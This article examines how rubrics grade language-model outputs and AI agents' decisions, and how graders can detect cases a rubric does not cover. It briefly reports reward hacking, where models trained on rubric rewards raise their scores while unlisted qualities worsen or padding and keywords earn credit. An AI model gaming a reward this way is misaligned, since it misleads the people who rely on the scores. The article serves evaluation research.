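# Detecting when a decision falls outside what a grading rubric was meant to cover

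## Rubric grading and what it means for a case to fall outside it

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers have used rubrics to mark essays for decades. AI developers now use them to grade what large language models (LLMs) write and do, because much of that work has no single right answer that a program could check. The grader can be a person or another AI model, called an LLM judge. The grader gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score.

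A rubric's intended coverage is the kinds of case its writers had in mind and the qualities they meant to assess in those cases. Eventually a grader will face a case that depends on something outside that coverage. The grader can still score every criterion, and the formula will still produce a number that looks like any other. Evidence of the omission therefore has to come from an audit of the criteria, signs that the case is unusual, a grader's low confidence or refusal to give a verdict, disagreement among graders, or the judgment of somebody who has not seen the rubric.

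### From verdicts to a score

Criteria can be very narrow. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a legal task in which an AI system reads eight documents, including a draft services agreement and a procurement policy, and writes a memo for a company's procurement committee. The rubric for that one memo has 73 criteria. One of them requires the executive summary to include the total contract value of $43.2 million, and the grader marks it pass or fail.

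Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present open-source software for this kind of grading. The program sends the grader model a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one point does not color the verdict on the next. The model answers "met" or "unmet" and adds a sentence or two of explanation. Write *v* for the verdict on a criterion (1 if met, 0 if unmet) and *w* for its weight. The score is then

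$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weights of all the criteria the grader marked as met, and the denominator is the most points a case could earn. Weights can be negative to penalize faults, and the software limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric awards 5 points for the correct diagnosis and 3 for naming a follow-up test, and deducts 2 for a wrong dose. An answer with the right diagnosis, no test and a wrong dose scores (5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.38.

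Other formulas would score that answer differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault avoided and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which would make the score 5/10. *V-Rubrics* (2026) adds a veto, so that a confirmed fault of a listed kind cancels credit earned elsewhere. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is still a plain sum or average, which becomes a weighted sum when the task specifies what matters more. The weights are judgments and can be poor. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more of the score on requirements that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential.

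The resulting scores are used in evaluation and in training. Dixit and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Are We Grading Properly?* how scoring works in HealthBench Professional, a medical test with 525 conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria. A model's score on a conversation is its points for met criteria divided by the maximum available. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind that earned more. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as the same sort of weighted sum. An omission from the rubric can therefore do more harm in training than in evaluation, where it only misleads the reader. Mahmoud and colleagues saw rubric scores rise during training while qualities missing from the rubric got worse.

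### The six elements of a decision

Most of these rubrics grade a text, but a decision-quality checklist grades how somebody made a decision, given what they knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. For example, a driver who skips car insurance for a year has made a bad decision even if they have no accident. The approach comes from decision analysis, the field that Ronald Howard created. Howard co-founded the consulting firm Strategic Decisions Group, whose page *The Clarity Test* quotes him arguing as early as 1968 that a decision can fairly be judged only on the process and information behind it.

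Howard's original scheme had three parts: what we want, what we can do and what we know. The current version has six, which Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer set out in their 2016 book *Decision Quality*. The frame is the problem, including what there is to decide. Alternatives are the available actions. Information covers what the decision-maker knows or believes but cannot control, and values are what they hope to achieve. Reasoning combines alternatives, information and values into a choice, and commitment turns the choice into action.

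*Decision Quality* (Keelin, Schoemaker and Spetzler, 2019), a teaching booklet with the same title as the book, turns the elements into a checklist. The user rates each element from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means that further effort would not be worthwhile. The booklet treats a decision as only as good as its weakest element, rather than scoring it by a weighted sum. Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) illustrates this idea with a chain.

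The choice of rule can change the overall score considerably. In *Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition*, Cheraghi, Bratvold and colleagues (2026) applied the checklist to their own simulation of an energy company's investments. They gave themselves 80 percent for frame, 50 for alternatives, 60 for information, 85 for values, 80 for reasoning and 40 for commitment, and explained each rating in a paragraph. For example, they rated alternatives low because the simulated company always had to spend its whole budget on the same three sectors. The plain average of the six ratings is about 66 percent, while the weakest-link rule gives 40 percent.

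### A purchase that scores six out of six

A checklist of this kind can miss what matters, as in this invented case. A company uses an AI agent to buy its supplies, and an AI grader checks every purchase against six equally weighted items, one for each element. The company's purchasing staff wrote the items for one-off purchases, in which the two sides agree on a price, the goods arrive, the company pays, and the two sides have no further dealings.

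The agent now needs shipping cartons and signs a twelve-month contract with the cheapest reliable supplier. One clause lets the supplier's AI agent change prices, quantities and delivery dates without the buyer's approval.

| Element | Item on the rubric | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | State what the company needs, by when and within what budget | Specified 40,000 cartons, a start date and a budget | Met |
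| Alternatives | Compare at least three offers | Compared four | Met |
| Information | Check each supplier's price and delivery record | Checked both for all four | Met |
| Values | Apply the company's priorities on cost, quality and speed | Ranked the offers by those priorities | Met |
| Reasoning | Choose the offer that the comparison supports | Chose the top-ranked offer | Met |
| Commitment | Place the order and name a person to receive the goods | Signed, and named the warehouse manager | Met |

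The score is 6 out of 6, and every verdict is correct. Yet the company has agreed to let a supplier's software set the terms of its purchases for a year. A purchasing manager who read the contract would probably refuse to sign it. No rubric item covers control over later decisions. One-off purchases didn't need one, because their terms are final once both sides agree.

### Coverage gaps and four other faults

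The carton contract is a coverage gap, meaning a case in which no criterion addresses something that should change the verdict. The rubric also omits the color of the cartons, but that doesn't create a gap because color would not change anybody's view of the purchase. Deciding whether an omitted matter *should* change the verdict requires someone to judge what the rubric's authors would want if they thought about it. An ordinary case can also be a coverage gap. For example, a one-off purchase from a supplier under trade sanctions would be one if the authors had forgotten sanctions.

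RIFT, a catalogue of the ways rubrics fail, has an entry for a similar problem called "missing criteria". In Dixit and Hosseini's version, the rubric omits a checkable requirement that the prompt implies, so the grader has no criterion for evaluating it. A coverage gap is somewhat broader, since the prompt need not imply the missing requirement. A request for cartons, for example, implies nothing about who may rewrite the terms; the contract introduced that problem. In both cases, as Karkehabadi and colleagues note, an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is absent from its rubric.

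Missing criteria seem to be common. Dixit and Hosseini had five AI models inspect the HealthBench Professional rubrics, and by majority vote the models found a criterion missing in 89.1 percent of the conversations. But the models often disagreed about where the rubrics' faults lay, and a missing criterion may not change any verdict, so the figure is not an estimate of how often coverage gaps occur.

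Other faults can look like a coverage gap because they also produce scores that nobody should trust. For example, a criterion may be vague. Suppose the values item called for "a reasonable price", and one grader accepted a price 8 percent above the market while another rejected it. The rubric does address the disputed point, and replacing "reasonable" with a figure would settle it. Aich and colleagues class this kind of ambiguity as a problem of reliability, meaning whether repeated grading gives the same result. They class missing criteria as a problem of content validity, meaning whether the items represent what the rubric is for. A rubric can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, which they consider the most important failure.

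An unresolved trade-off is another kind of case. Suppose the company drops its equal weights and compares a cheap, slow purchase with a fast, expensive one. The rubric has items for both price and speed, but nobody has decided how much each counts, so the rubric doesn't determine which purchase is better. A statement of priorities would resolve the trade-off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one permitted set of weights favors answer A by 0.70 to 0.30 and another favors answer B by the same margin. Such conflicts make up part of the paper's TradeoffBench test.

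Sometimes the information item applies, but the grader can't assess it because evidence such as the supplier's delivery record is missing from the file. Rao and Callison-Burch let the grader answer "cannot assess" and let the user choose how the software treats the item. The carton purchase scores 5/5 if the software skips the item and 5/6 if it counts the item as zero.

Finally, the grader can be wrong, as when it marks the alternatives item as met even though the agent compared only two offers. Mahmoud and colleagues isolate such errors by having a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They collected 53,447 instances in which the grader newly credited a criterion during training and the whole panel rejected it. In about a third of these, the answer met only part of a criterion that had multiple requirements.

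Each of these faults has a different fix: clearer wording, stated priorities, the missing document, or a better grader. Even if the company made all four fixes, the carton contract would still score six out of six.

### Whether a broad item already covers the contract

One could object that the contract was never outside the rubric, because "frame" is a broad idea. Under that heading, Keelin and colleagues tell the decision-maker to ask whose choice it is and whether the problem is part of a bigger decision. Both questions apply directly to a contract that settles who will decide the terms from now on. A thoughtful grader could therefore mark the frame item unmet and be right in substance.

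The objection is strong against a checklist as open as the booklet's, but much weaker against the item the purchasing staff actually wrote, which concerns need, date and budget. A grader who fails the contract on that item has applied a standard from outside the rubric, and a colleague who reads the item literally and passes the contract has made no error. Lists also tend to encourage literal reading. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that telling graders what to attend to also permits them to ignore the rest.

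Loose reading can just as easily help the contract pass. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five AI graders with the majority verdict of their panel on medical and science answers. All five gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. For GPT-4o-mini on science answers, 19.8 percent of verdicts were wrongly favorable and 4.4 percent wrongly unfavorable. In about a fifth of the undeserved credits that the team collected during training, the grader had checked only that the answer touched on the right topic. Such a grader would tick "frame" after finding a neat paragraph about the purpose of the purchase. The error rates may differ for contracts, but a broad rubric item allows the same mistake.

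Suppose the grader stretches the item and fails the contract. Under equal weights the score falls to 5/6, which might still be enough for approval, but under the weakest-link rule the purchase would be rejected. In both cases, the purchasing staff see "frame: unmet" and will probably conclude that the agent described its needs badly. They may adjust the agent to write better descriptions. They do not learn that they never considered contracts whose terms can change after signing, so they add no item for them, and the verdict on the next such contract depends on whether its grader happens to stretch the same words. They could learn of this gap from the written explanation behind the verdict, if somebody reads it, though Rao and Callison-Burch caution that such explanations are after-the-fact rationalizations and do not replace human review.

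The company should add an item on control of later terms, which would help with this contract, but no fixed list can serve every purpose. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true objective with which the rubric's scores have zero correlation. This shows that such a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is for real companies or hospitals.

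### Why the score cannot reveal the gap

The contract scores 1, and so does a plain purchase of the same cartons at a fixed price with no clause about later changes. The agent handles both equally well on the six items, so the grader gives every item a 1 in both cases. The weights are also the same, and the formula has no other inputs.

The argument applies to the weighted sum and to any other formula that takes only the verdicts on listed items, including the weakest-link rule and the veto in *V-Rubrics*. If two cases have identical verdicts, such a formula gives them identical scores, whatever else differs between them.

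A formula can also give the same score to cases whose verdicts differ. Six yes-or-no items allow 64 patterns of verdicts but, with equal weights, only seven scores, so a purchase that fails only on frame gets the same 5/6 as one that fails only on commitment. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for training rewards in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Keeping the individual verdicts preserves these differences, but it doesn't help with the carton contract, because the clause about later changes never affected a verdict.

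Some systems replace the plain yes or no with the grader's estimated probability that a criterion holds. An odd case might then score slightly lower because the grader's verdict is less confident. But *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports that confident verdicts end up very close to 0 or 1 under this method, which leaves little room for such differences. The verdict here should also be confident, because the agent plainly did compare four offers.

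The argument does not fully apply to one arrangement that *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes, in which the grader reads the request, the answer and the whole list of criteria, then gives a single overall score. Because no formula computes the score, the grader could notice the clause and mark the purchase down. But the purchasing staff would see only a score of, say, 0.7, and could not tell whether the grader had objected to the clause, thought the price too high, or given one of the six items more weight than the staff intended.

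## Checking a rubric for missing criteria before use

Since the score cannot reveal the problem with the carton contract, the company could audit the rubric for gaps before using it to grade purchases. In such an audit, people or AI models compare the criteria with a description of the work and look for anything missing. They are checking the rubric's content validity, which is how well its criteria cover the work. An arithmetic test with no subtraction would lack content validity even if every question on it were good.

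### Rating the criteria already on the list

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published a way to put a number on content validity. A panel of *N* experts labels each criterion essential or not essential. If *n* of them call it essential, its content validity ratio (CVR) is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the whole panel calls the criterion essential, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. If five purchasing experts read the carton rubric and four call "compare at least three offers" essential, the ratio for that criterion is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

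Aich and colleagues apply Lawshe's ratio to rubrics for AI systems, using a simulated panel. A language model reads the task instruction and writes five one-line expert profiles, and a model then votes as each expert. For a review of how ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks, the panel was an emergency medical director, a paramedic who does quality checks, a cardiologist, a protocol compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The rubric's overall score is the average ratio across all its criteria.

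A rubric with a serious omission can still have a high average, because the experts vote only on the criteria already in it. Statistics By Jim gives the same warning in its introduction to the ratio. If the panel unanimously endorses the other five carton items, the rubric averages (5 + 0.6) / 6, or about 0.93, even though no item mentions control over later terms. Deleting the item about three offers would raise the average to 1.

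An auditor can also ask directly whether a rubric is missing anything. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents, two people reviewed each sampled task along with its rubric and the evidence available to the grader. One of their three questions was whether the rubric adequately covered the key conditions for success, and they answered yes for the vast majority of tasks. But those rubrics could still have important omissions that neither reviewer thought of.

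### Comparing the rubric's weights with the task's objectives

Aich and colleagues' other measure, representativeness, starts from the task, so it can detect something the rubric leaves out. Five simulated experts read the instruction and propose objectives, which the researchers' software merges into one list with weights that add up to 1. The experts then rate each criterion's relevance to each objective from 0 to 3. Multiplying these ratings by the criteria's weights, adding up the results for each objective, and rescaling the totals to add up to 1 gives the rubric's weight on each objective.

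Write *W* for the weights of the objectives and *A* for the weights the rubric gives them. Then

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \text{JSD}(W \parallel A)$$

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The calculation compares each set with the midpoint between them, $M_j = (W_j + A_j)/2$:

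$$\text{JSD}(W \parallel A) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j W_j \log_2 \frac{W_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j A_j \log_2 \frac{A_j}{M_j}$$

Suppose a task has three objectives with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rubric weights them 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The midpoints are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The sum for *W* is about 0.065 and the sum for *A* is about 0.152, so the divergence is about 0.108 and representativeness is about 0.89. That score looks high even though the rubric omits an objective worth a fifth of the task.

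A rubric that gave the three objectives weights of 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40 would also score about 0.89, although it covers all of them and only gets the proportions wrong. Smaller omissions are even harder to spot. A rubric that leaves out an objective worth 0.05 and covers the others in proportion has a representativeness of about 0.97.

An auditor would do better to read the weights one objective at a time, because a zero is then obvious. But a neglected objective may still have a little weight if someone rated a criterion as slightly relevant to it.

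The measure also depends on the list of objectives. The simulated experts work from the instruction, and an instruction to buy 40,000 cartons gives them little reason to propose "keep control of the terms after signing". If none of them proposes that objective, it is missing from *W*, and a rubric that omits it can still score a perfect 1.

### Damaging good rubrics on purpose

Aich and colleagues damaged rubrics in known ways to find out what such measures can detect. They drew the types of damage from the nine entries in RIFT, their catalogue built from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics.

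The researchers started with 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks such as reports and audits, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks. From these they made 720 damaged copies, each with one kind of defect. The defect affected about half the criteria in 480 copies, and about a quarter or three quarters in the other 240. They handled faulty weights in a separate experiment. For every copy they computed 17 signals, including the average CVR, representativeness, the number of criteria, and how relevant the criteria were to the task's objectives.

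| Failure | What is wrong with the rubric | Main change in the signals |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no stated standard | Relevance dips slightly |
| Ungrounded verification | A criterion demands a fact check but supplies no answer or source | Relevance dips slightly |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 3.9 fewer criteria on average, and higher relevance |
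| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the prompt requires | 7.3 fewer criteria on average |
| Rigid | A criterion is stricter than the task | CVR drops sharply |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same thing | 7.3 more criteria on average |
| Hackable | Padding or keywords can earn full marks | CVR drops most of all |
| Misaligned | A criterion grades something the task did not ask for | CVR drops sharply |
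| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh essential ones | Weights stop matching the panel's view of importance |

Aich and colleagues then trained a simple statistical classifier to name the defect from the changes in the signals. It was right for 75.0 percent of the 480 half-damaged copies, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A language model that read each rubric and named the defect directly was right 56.7 percent of the time.

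The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language model because its test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, for which the right answer was "none". It recognized only 18 percent of those as sound. On the damaged copies alone, its accuracy works out to about 61 percent. Still, a reviewer that finds fault with most good rubrics is a poor source of warnings, which is another reason for caution about the missing criteria that AI models reported in HealthBench Professional.

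Deleting half the criteria at random did not significantly change the average CVR, since the remaining criteria were as essential as before. Representativeness fell only slightly, probably because most objectives kept some of their criteria and the formula then rescaled what was left.

### When there is no intact version

A short rubric is evidence of missing criteria only if somebody knows how long it should be. The classifier in this experiment effectively had that information, because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and the intact original. The purchasing staff have no original to compare with their six-item rubric, so they can't tell from its length whether criteria are missing.

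Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosis outside their experiment would need norms taken from a population of rubrics. Norms for length would be loose at best. Most of the human-written rubrics in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which cover everyday requests to AI models, have four to six items, while the legal rubrics that Karkehabadi and colleagues used for testing have 58 to 73. Even within one kind of task, a rubric might be short because its writer combined several requirements into one item. A more basic limitation is that the experiment deleted only criteria that an expert had already thought of.

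A second rubric, written independently for the same work, could stand in for the missing original. Any criterion that appears in only one of the two is a possible omission from the other. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much rubrics can differ even when the same model writes them. The model wrote three for each of a set of programming tasks. On average, the three versions were about equally good at telling better code from worse, and the share of weight they put on each broad area differed by at most 0.005. But the score for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. Comparing only the weight on each broad area would have missed these differences.

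People or models that write rubrics independently can still omit the same criteria, and models seem to leave out many that people include. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators separately write a rubric for each request, without seeing any answers, and had a senior reviewer merge the results. Rubrics written by models matched at most 53.8 percent of the human criteria. AI judges picking the better of two answers were about 27 percentage points less accurate with model-written rubrics than with the human ones. Using a poor rubric can even be worse than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that rubrics written from the prompt alone cut one judge's accuracy from 55.6 to 42.9 percent.

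The human rubrics are also an incomplete standard. Zhang and colleagues' senior reviewer kept only the criteria that both annotators agreed on. This makes the test more objective, but it discards anything that only one annotator noticed. An auditor looking for gaps would want to start with those discarded criteria.

### Checking against the prompt

Another way to find missing criteria without an intact version of the rubric is to check the rubric against the prompt. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a system that writes rubrics automatically. A model splits the prompt into separate requirements and marks each as covered, partly covered or uncovered. It then writes new criteria for those not fully covered.

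The check made little difference. It raised the average rubric from 23.9 criteria to 24.6, and agreement with expert-written rubrics stayed at 0.362, where 1 means that both rubrics rank a set of answers identically. (Later steps, which looked for flaws in sample answers, raised agreement to 0.395.) The drafts apparently covered most of what the prompts stated outright, so the remaining disagreement must have had other causes, such as requirements that the prompts left unstated.

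An auditor who starts from a draft may also think along the same lines as its writer. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes instructions meant to prevent this. A model first flags any criterion that tests one item from a longer list or one step of a longer procedure. It then researches the question as if there were no draft and looks for the rest of each list or procedure. This should work well when the rubric already includes a criterion from the same list or procedure as the missing one. The carton rubric has no item about contract terms, so the model would have no criterion to extend.

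### Searching the documents

Legal work gives an auditor more information, because the requirements are often buried in the documents. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested how many of an expert's criteria a model could find there without seeing the expert's rubric. They developed their method on 16 tasks involving legal review and corporate deals, and tested it on four others.

The system searches the same documents in several ways. One process proposes criteria freely. Another goes through the contracts provision by provision, a third tracks each person or company across documents, and a fourth checks whether the finished memo should reflect each stated fact. A final process adds missing figures and references to the others' criteria. After removing duplicates, the system had 336 to 478 candidate criteria per test task.

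These pools matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. The kind of search mattered much more than the amount. During development, going through contract provisions added 10 percentage points, following names across documents added 9, and starting from stated facts added 6, while generating more candidates along the existing lines added at most 1.5.

Grading a memo against 400 criteria is impractical, so the system has to select some of them. Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked each candidate by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in the pool, on the theory that recurring requirements are probably important. The top 60 matched only 0.349 of the expert criteria. When the researchers used the expert rubric to select candidates, 60 were enough to match the full pool's 0.876. They call this 52.7-point difference the coverage-selection gap.

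Ranking candidate criteria by frequency was a poor way to find the important ones. Variants of one common requirement can fill the top of the ranking, while an important requirement that appears only once ranks near the bottom. Even the top 200 candidates matched only 72.2% of the expert criteria. Asking a language model to prune the pool also failed to help, because it discarded useful but uncommon criteria. This is discouraging for anyone auditing a rubric, because the criteria it lacks are likely to be uncommon ones.

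The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. There were only four test tasks, all from one field. The same AI model generated the candidates and decided which matched an expert criterion, with no human check. If the model was too lenient, the true figure is below 0.876. But the difference between the two ways of choosing was large on every task: the top 60 candidates matched between 0.315 and 0.373 of the expert criteria without the expert rubric, and between 0.863 and 0.897 with it.

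Using the expert rubric as the answer key also means that a candidate matching none of the expert's criteria counts as surplus, even if the expert forgot something. Some of the several hundred candidates per task may be real omissions from the expert rubrics, and the study's method cannot distinguish these from padding. In an audit, a person would have to read the candidates and decide which ones belong in the rubric.

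### What an auditor can name in advance

Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, argue that nobody can tell from a rubric alone that it is incomplete. In their invented example, a user asks for a "Total" column on one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric requires the column, correct sums and no changes elsewhere. It looks complete until one AI system enters formulas and another pastes in the finished numbers. Both get the same score, but only the formulas will update when somebody edits the sales figures. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore look for missing criteria by comparing different attempts at a task.

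Their claim is too strong as a general rule. Anybody who has inherited a spreadsheet full of pasted numbers could have named that criterion before seeing any attempts. On first reading the carton rubric, a lawyer who had dealt with contracts that one side can rewrite would probably have asked who controlled the later terms. But a panel auditing that rubric is more likely to consist of carton buyers, so someone would have had to add the lawyer.

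Better models will be able to identify more missing criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that cut the accuracy gap between model-written and human rubrics on RubricBench from 24.1 points to 0.3. Human rubrics still did better on rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when a model should refuse a request. Such a weakness barely affects an average over many ordinary cases, but it could be decisive in the few cases where it matters.

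Some requirements also come from outside the material that an auditor has. Karkehabadi and colleagues attributed 20 percent of their system's misses on one development task to knowledge that was not in the documents. The company's problem is mostly timing. A provision-by-provision search of the carton contract would very likely flag the clause that lets the supplier's agent change the terms. But when the purchasing staff wrote their rubric, an audit would have had only one-off orders to search. By the time the twelve-month contract arrives, the rubric is already in use, and somebody needs a reason to examine this purchase more closely than the ordinary ones around it.

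## Recognizing a case unlike those the rubric was written for

One reason to examine a purchase more closely is that the rubric was written for a different kind. A grader can notice this without knowing what the rubric is missing. The purchasing staff could hardly have predicted the clause in the carton contract, but they knew they were writing the rubric for one-off purchases, and a twelve-month contract is not one.

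### Stating what the rubric is for

The simplest way to use that knowledge is to write a scope statement, a short list of the decision types the rubric is meant to cover. Before grading, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into types) labels each case with a type from the list or with "none of these". Cases that match no type go to a person.

Chatbot developers use the same device for requests their systems can't handle. *Beyond the Known* (2024) gives a typical prompt that lists the supported types of request with examples of each and tells the model to return one of them or "unknown". The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also define the out-of-scope label. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) starts with a small classifier and uses a language model only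 when the classifier is uncertain. The language model then chooses one of the classifier's top candidates or rejects them all, but it can't correct the classifier's confident mistakes because those cases never reach it.

Classifiers have often failed to recognize inputs that fit none of their categories. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) tested them on 150 types of request, mixed with requests that fit no type. Classifiers with an extra out-of-scope category sorted about 90 percent of the ordinary requests correctly but recognized only 10 to 47 percent of those that fit no type. Language models also had difficulty with this in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024), and they did worse as the number of types grew or the types became broader.

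The rubric's writers decide how broad each type is. "Buying supplies" includes the carton contract, while "buying goods once, on terms that are final when both sides sign" excludes it. But the staff would write the narrower version only if they realized they were assuming final terms, and people rarely write down an assumption that has always held.

### Measuring the distance to past cases

Distance-based detection needs only a collection of past cases that the rubric suited, not a description of the rubric's scope. A language model turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Texts with similar content get similar coordinates, so a new case is unusual if it lies far from the past ones.

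*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) measures the distance from a new case to its *k*-th nearest known case. If *z* is the new case's embedding and $z_{(k)}$ is that of the *k*-th nearest known case, both scaled to length 1, the distance is

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With *k* = 10, for example, a single odd purchase in the records can't make the next odd purchase look normal.

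The method also needs a cutoff. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is to compute the same distance for each of the *n* known cases, sort the results from smallest to largest, and use the one at position *n*(1 − α), where α is the share of known cases that would count as unusual. For a company with 400 past purchases and an α of 5 percent, the cutoff is the 380th distance, and any new purchase with a larger distance is flagged.

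This rule sets the false alarm rate at about 5 percent, as long as ordinary purchases don't change. It does not determine how many truly different purchases the method will miss. Measuring that requires examples of different cases, which essay graders have long collected.

### Off-topic essays

By 2006 the testing organization ETS was selling Criterion, a web service that scored student essays for more than 500,000 subscribers. The scoring program had no component for judging whether an essay was on topic, so a separate check had to do that. *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data* (Higgins, Burstein and Attali, 2006) reports that the check had to deal with students who pasted in the wrong essay, typed gibberish or copied out the question. One student wrote a friendly letter to the computer explaining that her school didn't require this section of the test.

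The check Criterion used at the time, method A, represented each essay by how often each word appeared in it, giving extra weight to rarer words. It measured the similarity of two texts as the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. It compared a new essay with 200 to 300 human-scored essays on the same question and with the question itself, and flagged the essay if both similarities were unusually low.

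Method B looked for words that were common in essays on this question but rare in essays on others. A typical cutoff was the fifth percentile of the known essays. Method C needed no earlier essays on the question. It compared the new essay with its own question and 34 others, and accepted the essay if its own question was among the ten most similar. A second classifier looked for bad-faith essays by signs such as short length and words like "hello" and "thanks".

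| Method | On-topic essays flagged | Wrong-topic essays missed | Bad-faith essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: similarity to scored essays and the question | 5.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| B: words typical of the question | 4.7% | 28.2% | 16.8% |
| C: no earlier essays needed | 6.8–9.6% | 22.9% | 25.7% |

All three methods missed more than a fifth of the wrong-topic essays, even though these were complete essays on a different question. ETS was willing to accept a fairly high miss rate because it considered it worse to wrongly tell a student that an essay was off-topic.

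False alarms were more common for some groups of students than others. Louis and Higgins tested a similar method on four kinds of essay in *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts* (2010). It wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of essays by advanced writers answering fairly long questions, but 9.7 percent of those by English learners answering one-sentence questions. Correcting the learners' spelling first cut their rate to 5.4 percent, so misspellings had caused many of their false alarms.

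Checks of this kind are still standard. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, writes that scoring systems typically screen out essays that are off-topic, repetitive, memorized or of unusual length before scoring. MY Access!, a commercial writing program, flags essays as off-topic if they contain too few relevant keywords, according to its help pages (*Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions*, 2026). Newer methods use embeddings. Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, trained one model both to score essays and to flag off-topic ones by their distance from the normal range. It outperformed earlier methods on two collections of essays.

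The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that a program scored 9.69 million answers to the state's reading and writing tests, and that 28.2 percent of them also went to people. Most of these were random checks or answers on which the program had low confidence. Only about 2.3 percent of all answers went to people because they were flagged as unusual. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) states that the human score replaces the program's.

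One of the Texas flags marks answers made up largely of words that did not appear in the program's training sample. Human experts gave 97 to 100 percent of these answers a zero, depending on the question. The answers were unlike the others, but the rubric already had the right score for them, and the agency is considering whether to stop sending them to people. Another flag marks scores that look odd, such as a good score for a very short essay. The experts' scores for these answers ranged from zero to full marks, so human review was more useful. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, also found that some of ETS's flags were more consistent than others at picking out essays that people would score differently.

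Essays written by AI can be fluent, on topic and of normal length, and the traditional flags for unusual essays were not designed to catch them. Hao reports that ETS's scoring program gave them higher marks than human graders did. The program had learned from essays by people, in which good grammar usually accompanies good reasoning. Specialized detectors can identify AI-written essays with high accuracy.

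### SHIFT-JEV: does distance predict mistakes?

Essay flags identify strange answers, but a company also wants to know when its grader is likely to be wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distance helps predict this. The paper studied decision models, which are language models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of options. A program might use one to route a support ticket or check a document against a rule.

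The main experiments used two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, each trained three times from different random starting points. The training tasks were sorting news stories, judging the tone of film reviews, and answering yes-or-no and science questions. The researchers then tested the models under ten changed conditions, including new subjects, different proportions of correct answers, and altered lists of options. Before any additional training, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 73.3 percent on familiar tasks to 18.4 percent when it had to sort bank customers' requests into 77 types, but it remained confident.

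Two of the tests resemble grading a case that the rubric doesn't cover. In one, the models had to sort requests into 15 types or choose "none of the above", which was correct for half of the requests. The smaller model got 68.0 percent right and the larger one 86.8 percent, four to five points below their accuracy on familiar tasks. A model can often recognize that nothing on a list fits, as long as "none of the above" is an option.

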